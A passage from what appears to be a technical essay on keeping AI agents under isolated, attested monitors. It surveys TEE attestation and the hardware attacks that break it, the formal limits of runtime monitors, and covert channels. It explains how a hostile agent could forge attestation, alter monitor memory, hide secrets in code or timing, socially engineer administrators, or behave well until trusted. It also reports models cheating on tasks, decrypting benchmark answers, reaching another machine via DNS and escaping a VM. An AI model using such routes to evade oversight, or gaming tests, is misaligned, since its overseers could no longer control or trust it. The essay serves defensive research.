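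*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a regulator could use TEEs to run confidential tests of a model, or to count a chip's arithmetic operations, without relying on the company to report honestly. It warns that TEEs weren't designed to withstand physical attacks by a hostile owner, and that evidence from one chip may reveal little about a system with thousands.

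*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise judged that this use still needs research, and cited an earlier finding that confidential computing couldn't span multiple GPUs. Yin and Wang have since run protected workloads across two B300 GPUs, with fast direct transfers between them. However, a customer still can't get attestation evidence about the software and routing tables that control the switches between the GPUs.

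### Tying the hardware to a record of actions

Investigators usually want to know what an agent did, but attestation describes the machine it ran on. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes linking the two. The agent's software keeps a signed, hash-chained record of each action, who authorised it and its outcome. If someone secretly replaces the model or disables a filter, that software can still produce records with valid signatures. Sokolov therefore has a TPM sign a quote that covers the hash of the outcome, a fresh nonce and measurements of the machine and the model.

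Each action gets two verdicts. The first, based on the record, is authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. The second, based on the hardware evidence, is attested if the platform matches the reference values, contested if it doesn't, or expired if the evidence is out of date. The most revealing combination is an action that looks authorised but comes from a contested platform, because the record is in order even though the machine isn't the one the operator described.

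Sokolov tried four cases, all with an authorised action:

| What the test changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Attested |
| The measurement that stood for the model | Contested |
| An old quote in reply to a new challenge | Expired |
| The outcome attached to a genuine quote | Rejected |

The experiment used a software imitation of a TPM, an invented record and a simplified verifier. In a follow-up, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), Sokolov sent similar evidence to Veraison, a real open-source verifier. Veraison rejected a changed outcome and a damaged signature but accepted a replayed quote, because its rules for this type of TPM evidence never compared the nonce in the quote with the one in the challenge. Sokolov reported the flaw and wrote a fix. With the fix, the same quote passed in its own session and failed in a later one. The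 TPM was still an imitation, but the flaw was in the verifier, so it would also affect evidence from a real chip.

In the follow-up, the verifier's reference value already included the hash of the correct outcome. A working agent's outcomes aren't known in advance, so someone would have to supply a new reference value for each action. If that value came from the agent's own record, a match would show only that the record and the quote were consistent.

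A TPM also receives all its measurements from other software. If the agent takes over that software after start-up, it can submit the hash of a false outcome, and the TPM will sign it.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. AEGIS also checks for suspicious combinations of actions across agents on the same cluster. This could reveal an agent that misbehaves while running exactly the approved code, provided that AEGIS observes the relevant actions and the limits prohibit them.

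## How trusted execution environments have leaked

An attestation quote is only as reliable as the processor that signs it. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets that a trusted execution environment (TEE) was supposed to protect, and in several cases they could also forge quotes. An agent could use few of these attacks if it can only run programs on the monitor's machine and many more if it controls the hypervisor, but some of the most damaging also require a person to open the server.

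### Why a shared processor leaks

A TEE hides data from the host, but the protected program still runs on the host's hardware, and how it uses that hardware depends on the data. Suppose the monitor looks up each requested file in a table of rules. It reads one part of memory for the payroll and another for the source code. Anyone who can tell which part it read learns which file was requested, without decrypting anything. An unintended leak like this, through timing, memory traffic, power use or another physical effect, is called a side channel.

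Shared caches, which Guillotine's design avoids, are a common source of leaks. A cache holds recently used data, which a program can read faster than data in main memory. The time a program's own memory accesses take can therefore reveal something about the activity of another program that shares the cache.

The host also assigns memory to a protected machine in blocks called pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and intervenes when the machine needs a page that isn't available. *SparSEEty* (2026) describes how a host can track a protected machine's page accesses, memory allocation and disk requests. These signals are more dependable than timing because the host receives them in normal operation.

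Speculative execution is another source of leaks. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. It discards the results of a wrong prediction, but traces can remain in the caches, including traces of data that the program was not allowed to read. Power use and radio emissions also vary with the work a processor does, and ClawGuard relied on this effect.

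Memory traffic leaks even though the processor encrypts it. If m is the data, a its address and k the key, current server TEEs store

c = E(k, a, m),

so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value. Suppose the monitor writes each verdict to a fixed address. Someone recording the traffic can't read the verdict directly but can tell whether it matches the previous one. The encryption also lacks freshness, meaning that the processor can't distinguish current data from an authentic older copy. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, explain that Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened it to protect up to a terabyte on servers.

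### Software on the same machine

Foreshadow, which academic researchers disclosed in August 2018, exploited speculative execution in Intel processors with SGX. The attacker had to run software on the same machine, but didn't necessarily need administrator rights and needed no special equipment. The researchers extracted the key that a machine used to sign its attestation quotes. Intel responded by updating its microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, and issuing new attestation keys. Unmitigated Risk, a practitioner's timeline of such attacks, lists another SGX break, Downfall, from 2023.

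Such a flaw is especially worrying for an AI company because an agent that runs commands already has much of the access needed to exploit it. But vendors accept responsibility for these flaws and usually fix them, and most attacks reported since 2024 require more access.

### Control of the host

A TEE is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls the hypervisor. An AI agent could become such an attacker, since OpenAI's agents took administrator-level control of a package server in July 2026.

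Side channels become much clearer if the host can run a protected machine one instruction at a time, so Intel built a protection against this into TDX. In 2024, an attack called TDXdown defeated that protection, and Intel replaced it. The next year, Rauscher and colleagues reported in *TDXploit* that they could defeat the replacement and single-step the machine with an accuracy above 99.99%, higher than they could achieve with no protection at all. Each step took about 3.7 milliseconds, so a million instructions would take about an hour, and a monitor that enforced time limits could detect the delay. Intel has announced plans for another fix.

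In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) combined four side channels to follow a protected machine's memory accesses, using only the host's software. They didn't need to run the machine one instruction at a time. All three generations of Intel's Xeon server processors that they tested were vulnerable.

They then tried to recover the prompts of a language model running in a TDX machine. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into fragments and looks up a number for each one. Which memory it reads depends on the fragment, so the accesses reveal the text. Hornetz and colleagues scored each recovered prompt P′ against the original P as

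1 − d(P, P′) / max(|P|, |P′|),

where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other and |P| is the length of P. For example, a 50-character prompt with four wrong characters scores 92%. Over 500 questions, the average was 91.5% for the model Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. They recovered 287 and 316 of the prompts perfectly. In a test with invented personal profiles, they obtained complete credit card details from 79.2% of the prompts to Llama and 93.6% of those to Gemma.

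These experiments used small models on one popular program, llama.cpp, running entirely on the main processor. The host also needed about six hours of preparation, once for each running copy of the program. After that, a single reading of each prompt was enough, and the delay was too short for most users to notice. Hornetz and colleagues point out that a protected GPU would not have helped, because tokenisation happens on the main processor. *SparSEEty* also extracts text from language models in protected machines, but it targets systems that skip some of the model's calculations to save work.

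AMD's SEV-SNP has had more serious failures. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) used control of the hypervisor to extract cryptographic keys and passwords from protected machines. *Mior* (2026) showed that a malicious hypervisor could use software alone to read and change a protected machine's memory and forge valid attestation reports. The attack leaves critical memory protections switched off while the processor's start-up checks succeed. *SKYFALL* (2026) lets privileged software on AMD processors recover data from protected machines, as well as decrypted microcode. It exploits gaps in the fixes for an earlier family of flaws, and AMD has listed it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

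A host can also attack a guest through information it legitimately supplies. BadAML, presented in 2025, used the hardware description that a host gives its guest at start-up to access the guest's private memory. TDX can include this description in its measurements, but a verifier can use them to detect a change only if the cloud provider publishes values to compare them with.

### Hands in the data centre

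The memory-bus attacks of 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. All the attacks below need physical access to the server:

| Attack | Products affected | Cost of the hardware | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Access to protected memory |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Power to read, corrupt and replay protected memory |
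| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and programs' signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Low, according to its developers | Old data in place of new, and forged TDX attestation |

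Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM in software, but Battering RAM bypassed those fixes, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on both attacks. SecurityWeek noted that Battering RAM's interposer can stay inactive in the server to avoid detection.

WireTap and TEE.fail came from a group at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. WireTap extracted an attestation key from a machine that had passed Intel's checks as fully trusted, and it did so only by observing memory traffic. Four weeks later, TEE.fail did the same on newer servers with DDR5 memory. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for observing memory traffic at about $170,000, but TEE.fail used second-hand parts. Published estimates of how long the attack takes range from three to 15 minutes.

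TEE.fail also got around a recent improvement by AMD. An attacker can learn a lot from how encrypted memory changes, so AMD's newest processors stop the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted data. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, this closed the leak, but it did so only for attacks by software. Chuang and colleagues used an interposer, which reads the memory bus directly, to extract signing keys from a program inside a protected machine.

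In the newest result, *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a device that makes selected writes to memory disappear. The processor then reads the old data as if it were new, and the encryption does not detect this. For example, if the administrator withdraws the agent's access to the customer database, the change may never reach memory, and the monitor goes on applying the old rule. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe traffic and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop's device works at full speed and takes minutes to install.

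The memory-bus attacks on DDR5 servers require both the interposer and control of the host's software. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out that TEE.fail requires a compromised operating system kernel, and The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports a similar condition for DDRop. An AI that had taken over the host would already meet this condition, but it would still need a person to fit the interposer, and might deceive or pay a technician to do it. In a well-guarded data centre, there is a good chance that a guard or colleague would notice someone bringing in the equipment and installing it on a live server. An AI company that gives contractors unsupervised access to its servers has much less protection against this.

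### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a leaked secret

Suppose an attacker steals the key that the company's monitor uses to sign approved code. The company can replace the key once it learns of the theft, and the stolen one becomes useless.

A stolen attestation key is worse because the company relies on quotes to decide which machines may receive secrets. The attacker can write a quote that describes the reviewed monitor, sign it on an ordinary computer and send it to the key server. Because the nonce is fresh, the measurements match and the certificates lead back to Intel, the key server sends the signing key to an unprotected program. Replacing the signing key doesn't help, because the attacker can request the new one in the same way.

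Each Intel processor has its own attestation key, so a theft compromises only that processor's identity. But a verifier can't distinguish a quote signed with a stolen key from a legitimate one, as the test equipment maker Keysight (2025) observes. If the company's key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can buy a server, extract its key and impersonate a protected monitor without physical access to the company's machines.

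Researchers have tried this on blockchain networks, many of which use TEEs because their operators don't trust one another. An employee of Ritual, a company building such a network, reviews the attacks in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. With WireTap, the researchers used a forged quote to join the test version of one network and received the secret its members share. With TEE.fail, they produced a TDX quote containing nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust.

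Chuang and colleagues extended the result to GPUs. They could present an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as their own, and they used this to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running a language model application without any TEE protection. Forged evidence from the main processor hid that the GPU was in another machine, so the attack did not require a leak from NVIDIA's chip.

This matters most when an outsider uses attestation to check an AI company. The company has physical access to its own servers, so it could extract a key from one and forge evidence that a required guardrail was running. A regulator who accepted quotes from any genuine processor would therefore be relying mostly on the company's honesty.

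### Leaks that reveal a monitor's contents and attacks that change it

A monitor designed on Kerckhoffs's principle should keep working even if the agent reads its rules, so leaking those rules should do little harm. Other leaks let the agent impersonate the monitor or change its decisions.

| What the attacker gains | Examples | What an agent could do to a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The text a model processes | TDXRay, *SparSEEty* | Learn the judge's instructions |
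| A model's weights | HyperTheft | Test drafts on a copy of the judge |
| Keys in memory | Foreshadow, Heracles, TEE.fail | Sign approvals in the monitor's name |
| Power to change memory or restore old data | CacheWarp, Battering RAM, Mior, DDRop | Alter the rules, the verdicts or the record of past actions |
| Forged attestation | Foreshadow, WireTap, TEE.fail, Mior, DDRop | Replace the monitor with an impostor |

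Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes the attacks CacheWarp and HyperTheft. CacheWarp, from 2023, was the first attack to break SEV-SNP's integrity with software alone. In 2024, HyperTheft extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

The agent would often gain little from reading the judge's prompt, because the agent wrote the draft the judge is examining. But the prompt may also contain the judge's instructions, and if the company relies on the agent not knowing them, the leak defeats the check. The judge's stolen weights are more useful, since they give the agent its own copy of the judge.

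A passive leak can still let an attacker forge approvals if it exposes a key. TDXRay recovered an encryption key, but from a cipher implementation that researchers use as a benchmark because it leaks easily. Well-written cryptographic code is harder to attack through software side channels, but it did not stop TEE.fail, which extracted AMD users' signing keys from a version of the widely used OpenSSL library designed to run in constant time.

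Mior, Battering RAM and DDRop are more direct because they attack the monitor's memory, so even a monitor that holds no secrets would be vulnerable to them. Mior is the most dangerous of the three if an AI is the attacker, because it doesn't require anyone in the data centre.

### What the vendors exclude

Intel and AMD maintain that most of these attacks fall outside what their TEEs are meant to stop. Intel (2025) did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It explained that when an attacker has physical access, its memory encryption provides limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data, a limitation it had published in 2021. Intel added that an optional integrity mode on recent Xeon processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position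 for the later attack, which affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise puts physical attacks out of scope, and AMD planned no mitigations.

Intel and AMD treat TDXRay mainly as a problem for software developers. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) advises developers to follow Intel's guidance on side channels inside the TEE. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) calls the techniques already known, documented and out of scope for SEV-SNP. It recommends constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secrets, and code whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets.

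Chuang and colleagues reply that excluding physical attacks doesn't match how people use the technology. Vendors assume that the operator guards the server, but many customers choose TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. The exclusion was also easier to defend when an attack needed equipment costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. Hornetz and colleagues object that vendors leave side channels to developers who lack practical tools for finding leaks, let alone fixing them.

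Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, doesn't think a TEE should have to withstand its own host. The Ritual employee quotes her as calling that goal "a bad one". In her view, the technology is valuable because it makes forcing a cloud provider to hand over customers' data too expensive.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a company guarding its own servers against its own AI, but it leaves a serious gap for a regulator checking the company. Excluding side channels is harder to accept, because an AI that has taken over the hypervisor can exploit them without help. Engineers can follow the vendors' advice for a small rule checker, since they can examine every memory access in a thousand lines of code, but a learned judge depends on large libraries that nobody wrote with side channels in mind.

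Fixing one part of such a system can still add little delay. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the tokeniser's lookup table with one whose memory accesses look the same for every fragment. Lookups became 53 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds. If each took five microseconds, a prompt of 2,000 fragments would take an extra hundredth of a second, much less than the model takes to answer. However, the fix protects only the tokeniser, and *SparSEEty* attacks a later stage.

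### Proving who guards the machine

Several proposals accept that someone with physical access can break a TEE, so they try to establish who has that access. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the organisation that manages a server signs a certificate for the unique identifier of the server's processor. A verifier first checks the ordinary attestation evidence, then confirms that the processor's identifier is one the organisation has signed.

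This would stop an attacker who extracts a key from a server at home. The manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to the processor it came from, and the organisation never signed for that processor. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The scheme works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs, though Sakurai tested Arm's in an emulator because no production hardware existed. Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors.

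Proof of Cloud has the same aim and uses a second quote from a security chip, for which Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds. Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that a hostile host can't pass off a machine elsewhere as one in the data centre. They assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that it has no unknown flaws. When the cloud provider also runs the virtual version of the security chip, the guarantee depends on the provider's honesty.

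An alliance of blockchain projects keeps a registry, called Proof of Cloud, of processors and their locations. When the Ritual employee reviewed it in 2026, only its first level was operating, in which people visit and confirm that a provider controls particular hardware. They have to check every processor, so this would be hard to extend to a large data centre. The employee also found that every network that responded publicly to WireTap and TEE.fail either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

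A company that oversees its own AI has an easier task because it knows which servers it owns. Its key server can accept quotes only from a list of those servers' processors, as Chuang and colleagues also suggest. The list would exclude an impostor using a purchased machine. But neither the list nor TEE Anchor would stop an agent that used Mior to forge a report on one of the company's own servers, because that server's processor is on the list and in the right building. They also would not stop TDXRay or a technician who fitted an interposer.

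### Changing the processor

*KingsGuard* (Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, bugs in the program inside a TEE that could leak its secrets. The paper's modified processor marks sensitive data and anything computed from it. If the program tries to write marked data outside the TEE, the processor blocks the write unless the program reached that point by a route the developers approved in advance.

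For example, a monitor might need to release signatures but never the key that produces them. The developers would approve the route that ends in a finished signature. If a malformed request from the agent made the monitor jump to its output routine with the key instead, the route would not match the approved one, and the processor would write zeros.

Allaqband and colleagues built KingsGuard on a RISC-V processor. The design needed 10.8% more circuitry and ran 5.69% slower on average. It would require new chips, and it doesn't cover physical attacks, denial of service or timing side channels, though the researchers did combine it with an existing defence against cache timing. KingsGuard could limit the damage from a flaw in the monitor's code, but it would not have prevented WireTap, TEE.fail or DDRop.

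Preventing those attacks would require memory encryption that gives a different result at every write and detects old data. Chuang and colleagues consider doing this for a terabyte of memory an open research problem. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in its current processors, so servers already in use will remain vulnerable until their owners replace them. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX. A company that moves a small monitor from SGX to TDX will normally have to trust a guest operating system as well.

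## What an unreachable monitor still cannot detect or decide

Suppose the company's monitor meets all of Anderson's requirements: it checks every action the bug-fixing agent takes, the agent can't alter it, and engineers have proved its code correct. Suppose also that the processor doesn't leak data and no technician has tampered with the server. The agent could still do harm, because no monitor can enforce every rule, and a permitted message can leak a secret or mislead the person who reads it.

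### Rules that a monitor can enforce by halting the agent

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyzes monitors that can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. The paper includes reference monitors, security kernels and firewalls in this class. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done and is about to do, but no information about what it will do later or would have done with different data. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens.

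Formally, let σ be a run of the program, meaning a finite or endless sequence of steps, and let σ[..i] be its first i steps. A set G of acceptable runs is a safety property if, for every run σ outside G, there is some i such that

σ[..i]τ ∉ G for every continuation τ.

Every unacceptable run reaches a point after which nothing could make it acceptable. The monitor has to halt the agent just before that point.

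For example, the company may forbid the agent from contacting outside servers once it has read customer records. Suppose the agent downloads a package, reads the records and then tries to open an outside connection. Opening the connection would break the rule no matter what the agent did next, so the monitor can refuse it.

Suppose an agent that takes the customer database offline for repairs must eventually bring it back. No finite record can show that the agent has broken this rule, because it could still restore the database later. A ten-minute deadline would make violations visible in a finite record, turning the rule into a safety property, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it, because halting the agent doesn't stop the clock or restore the database. Schneider used a similar example to show that monitors can't enforce every safety property. If the deadline were 100 of the agent's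 own steps, the monitor could enforce it by halting the agent after step 99, which would satisfy the rule but leave the database offline.

The company could instead forbid the agent from ever taking the database offline. A monitor can enforce this stricter rule, but it will also block repairs that would have gone well.

### Holding actions and adding new ones

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold back a program's actions, release them later and insert actions of its own. Such a monitor could bring the database back itself when the agent failed to. But it would need the credentials and the code for the job, which would make it larger and harder to verify.

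Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of a rule that an agent must eventually confirm every payment it makes. A monitor that can hold actions enforces this rule by holding the payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then releasing both. A monitor that has to allow or block each action immediately can't enforce it, because the agent may never confirm a payment that has already gone through, and blocking the payment would also obstruct an agent that was about to confirm.

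Holding actions doesn't always work. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email if the agent needs the reply. The monitor also can't release the actions it has held until everything so far is in order. Suppose the agent takes a second database offline before it restores the first, a third before it restores the second, and so on forever. Every database is eventually restored, but at least one is always offline, so a monitor that waits for all of them to be running will never release the actions.

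Many rules also depend on a judgement, such as whether an email contains personal data. Ray shows that for any rate of missed violations, the information available to the judge sets a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions. Combining judges or adding further rules around them can't lower that minimum without new information. The company may also be unable to measure this trade-off from records of an unmonitored agent, because an agent may change its plans when the monitor blocks it.

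### Violations that no single run reveals

Some rules concern what an agent would have done if a secret had been different. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but not why she is busy. Suppose she is free on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the assistant offers Tuesday if her Thursday appointment is an ordinary meeting and Wednesday if it is a confidential interview. Either offer is harmless by itself, but anyone who knows the pattern can tell from the offer whether she has an interview.

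The rule that the assistant breaks compares two runs, t and t′:

if task(t) = task(t′) and free(t) = free(t′), then offer(t) = offer(t′).

This rule compares runs, and a single run always matches itself, so no single run can break it. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't detect any violation, however intelligent it is. A monitor could instead block every offer made after the assistant has read the reasons for her appointments, but it would then block harmless offers too.

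Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge the actions in such a pair of runs. The models approved almost every action when they judged it alone, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs. None of the six commercial and research guardrails in the survey compared runs. A company could do so by running the assistant twice and changing only the secret. But language models' answers vary at random, so the company would need many runs and would still have only statistical evidence.

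Other failures that build up over several actions are easier to catch. In 22 of 60 test runs, an agent made disclosures that the rules allowed individually but together exceeded the user's consent. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the task made no measurable difference, while one that tracked the combined effect of the actions prevented all such failures.

### The confinement problem

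Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can give confidential data to someone else's program and be sure that the data won't reach the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the faulty output as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

| Channel | Lampson's example | For the bug-fixing agent |
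|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the program's owner can read | A shared folder or package cache |
| Legitimate | The bill for the program's services | The code and messages the agent has to produce |
| Covert | The program's effect on the speed of the machine | The timing of permitted requests |

A monitor can block misuse of storage if its designers have identified every place where one program can leave data for another, but finding them all is difficult. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model in September 2026 after an agent used DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses, to reach a chatbot on another machine. Programs need DNS to look up addresses, so a designer can easily overlook it as a way to exchange messages.

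Covert channels are harder still to close. If a program can affect anything that an outsider can measure, however slightly, it can use that effect to send information. Random noise slows the transmission but doesn't prevent it, because the sender can repeat or encode the message so that it gets through reliably. Lampson's principle for closing such a channel is that the customer, not the program, should determine all of its input. For example, the monitor could release the agent's requests at fixed intervals and pad them all to the same size. This would slow the agent and add a lot of useless network traffic.

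An easier option is to limit how much information a channel can carry. Suppose the company reduces a leak to one bit per second. A payroll file of 200 kilobytes, or 1.6 million bits, would take more than 18 days to get out, and someone might notice in that time. A 256-bit cryptographic key would take just over four minutes. The limit protects large files, such as a model's weights, much better than it protects keys and passwords.

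### Content inside permitted messages

Agents that do useful work have to produce output, so a company can't close the legitimate channel. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) shows how much a monitor can guarantee about an agent's actions while this channel stays open. In the paper's example, a client hires an agent to look for security flaws in the client's websites. The contract names the sites the agent may contact, allows two kinds of web request, limits the agent to 10,000 requests, and lets it send its findings only to the operator's dashboard. The monitor allows an action only if that action, together with the earlier ones, satisfies the whole contract.

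Let P be any finite sequence of actions that the agent proposes, and let Run(P) be the sequence that remains after the monitor has refused the forbidden ones. David and colleagues proved, and checked in Lean, that

Run(P) satisfies the contract for every P.

The theorem holds for any agent, including one that is hostile or only pretending to share its operators' goals, as long as every relevant action reaches the monitor with an accurate description.

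That description covers the destination, the type of request and the declared category of data, but not the content. If the agent hides a client's password in the wording of an otherwise ordinary report to a permitted address, the monitor receives the same description as it would for an honest report. David and colleagues therefore exclude hidden content from the guarantee, as well as the agent's intentions and signals in the timing of its actions. They suggest a separate program to inspect content, but they treat it as a precaution that an attacker may get past.

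Adding content inspection to the monitor would reduce the gap but not eliminate it. Whenever the bug-fixing agent can choose between two equally good variable names, the choice can carry one bit, so 256 such choices could carry a 256-bit key. A program could remove this channel by rewriting the code with standard names and formatting before release, but that would make the code harder for people to read. The agent could also still encode bits by choosing between two equally good fixes.

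### People as part of the trusted computing base

A component belongs in the trusted computing base (TCB) if the system's security depends on it working properly, which is why the company's hypervisor is in it. By the same test, the TCB also includes the administrator who edits the rules, the engineer who approves releases, and anyone who would act on the agent's advice in a way that the monitor doesn't control. If the agent persuades the administrator that a rule is blocking an urgent repair, she may change the rule, and the monitor will correctly enforce the new one.

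Mickens and colleagues designed Guillotine on the assumption that a model might win over some of its administrators, so loosening the model's isolation takes several votes. *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* (2022) goes further and argues that every additional channel between an AI and its researchers is a risk, including a new tool for examining the AI's internal workings. In some cases, the expected harm might exceed the scientific benefit. The essay provides no measurements, and its argument seems stronger for conversation than for tools. An AI chooses its words when it writes to a researcher, but it may have little control over what a measurement of its internal state shows. Having more observers also makes it more likely that someone will notice an attempt at manipulation.

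A company can limit this risk by separating the engineers who talk to the agent from the administrators who can change its permissions. Instead of reading the agent's messages, the administrators could receive one of eight standard reports, such as "request refused" or "network limit reached". A choice among eight reports carries three bits, which leaves little room for persuasion or for explaining an unusual problem. An administrator who needs an explanation will have to ask an engineer who may already have accepted the agent's account.

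AI systems can also be recipients. Willison (2026) quotes Green's observation that the instructions agents left for each other in a shared package cache changed the recipients' behavior.

### Good behaviour under a known monitor

An agent that knows about the monitor can behave well wherever the monitor would catch misbehavior, whatever its goals. A year without violations is therefore weak evidence of what the agent would do with more freedom. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent is hostile and hiding it. If an honest agent and a hostile one would both obey the monitor, the company's estimate should still be 1% after a year without violations.

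Hidden tests can provide better evidence. Suppose a hostile agent recognises each test with probability q, behaves well if it does and misbehaves if it doesn't, while an honest agent always passes. If the tests are independent, n clean results change the odds that the agent is hostile as follows:

new odds = old odds × qⁿ.

Ten clean results reduce the 1% chance to about one in 100,000 if q is 0.5, but only to about 0.6% if q is 0.95. Hidden tests therefore become much less useful as AI systems get better at recognising them.

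Recent models are already fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as one or the other. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best. But a model that can answer correctly when asked directly doesn't necessarily think about the question while it works, or act on the answer.

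The system cards that developers publish with new models provide some evidence about this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge using the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

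Studies disagree about whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The sentence made little difference to its predecessor, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

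A model that recognises it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

A known monitor has the advantage that its restrictions apply equally to an agent that recognises every test. The danger comes when the company treats obedience as evidence of good intentions and relaxes the restrictions. For example, if the company stops blocking the agent's access to the payroll after a year without violations, a patient hostile agent can gain that access by obeying until then.

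### Whether isolation can hold a far more capable AI

The case for isolation is that a program can't do what its hardware and connections make impossible, however intelligent it is. A model can't create a missing wire between its processor and the monitor's memory by reasoning better. The theorem about alignment contracts covers every agent, and the seL4 proof covers every program that could run on the kernel, so both apply even to an AI much more capable than its designers.

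A small interface also limits what an AI can achieve through its output. If the AI can send only n bits, its operators can receive at most 2ⁿ different messages. With three bits there are eight, and the operators can decide in advance how to respond to each and check that every response would be acceptable. An AI can still do some valuable work through such a small interface. For example, an isolated AI could search for a proof of a theorem that its operators had chosen, and a simple checker could report only whether the proof was valid, so nobody would have to read anything the AI wrote.

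Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier, the company would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine and makes Anthropic's developers more productive. Anthropic reports that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do grows with the agent's access.

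Wider access also makes policy harder to write. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) discusses an agent whose permissions specified which booking service it could call but not whose reservations it could change. A sandbox could have limited the agent to that service, but it couldn't have identified which reservations were the user's.

Each service an agent can reach may also contain an unknown flaw. Suppose each has a 2% chance of containing a flaw the agent can exploit, independently of the others. With three services, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is about 6%. With 50, it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A more capable agent finds more flaws, so the 2% would rise.

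Virtual machines, the usual way to isolate an agent, may add flaws of their own. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) quotes a tester who suspected that the model GPT 5.6-Cyber could break out of one, and who became certain after seeing how, and how often, it succeeded. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many points of attack to hold a capable agent, since even connecting a display adds some.

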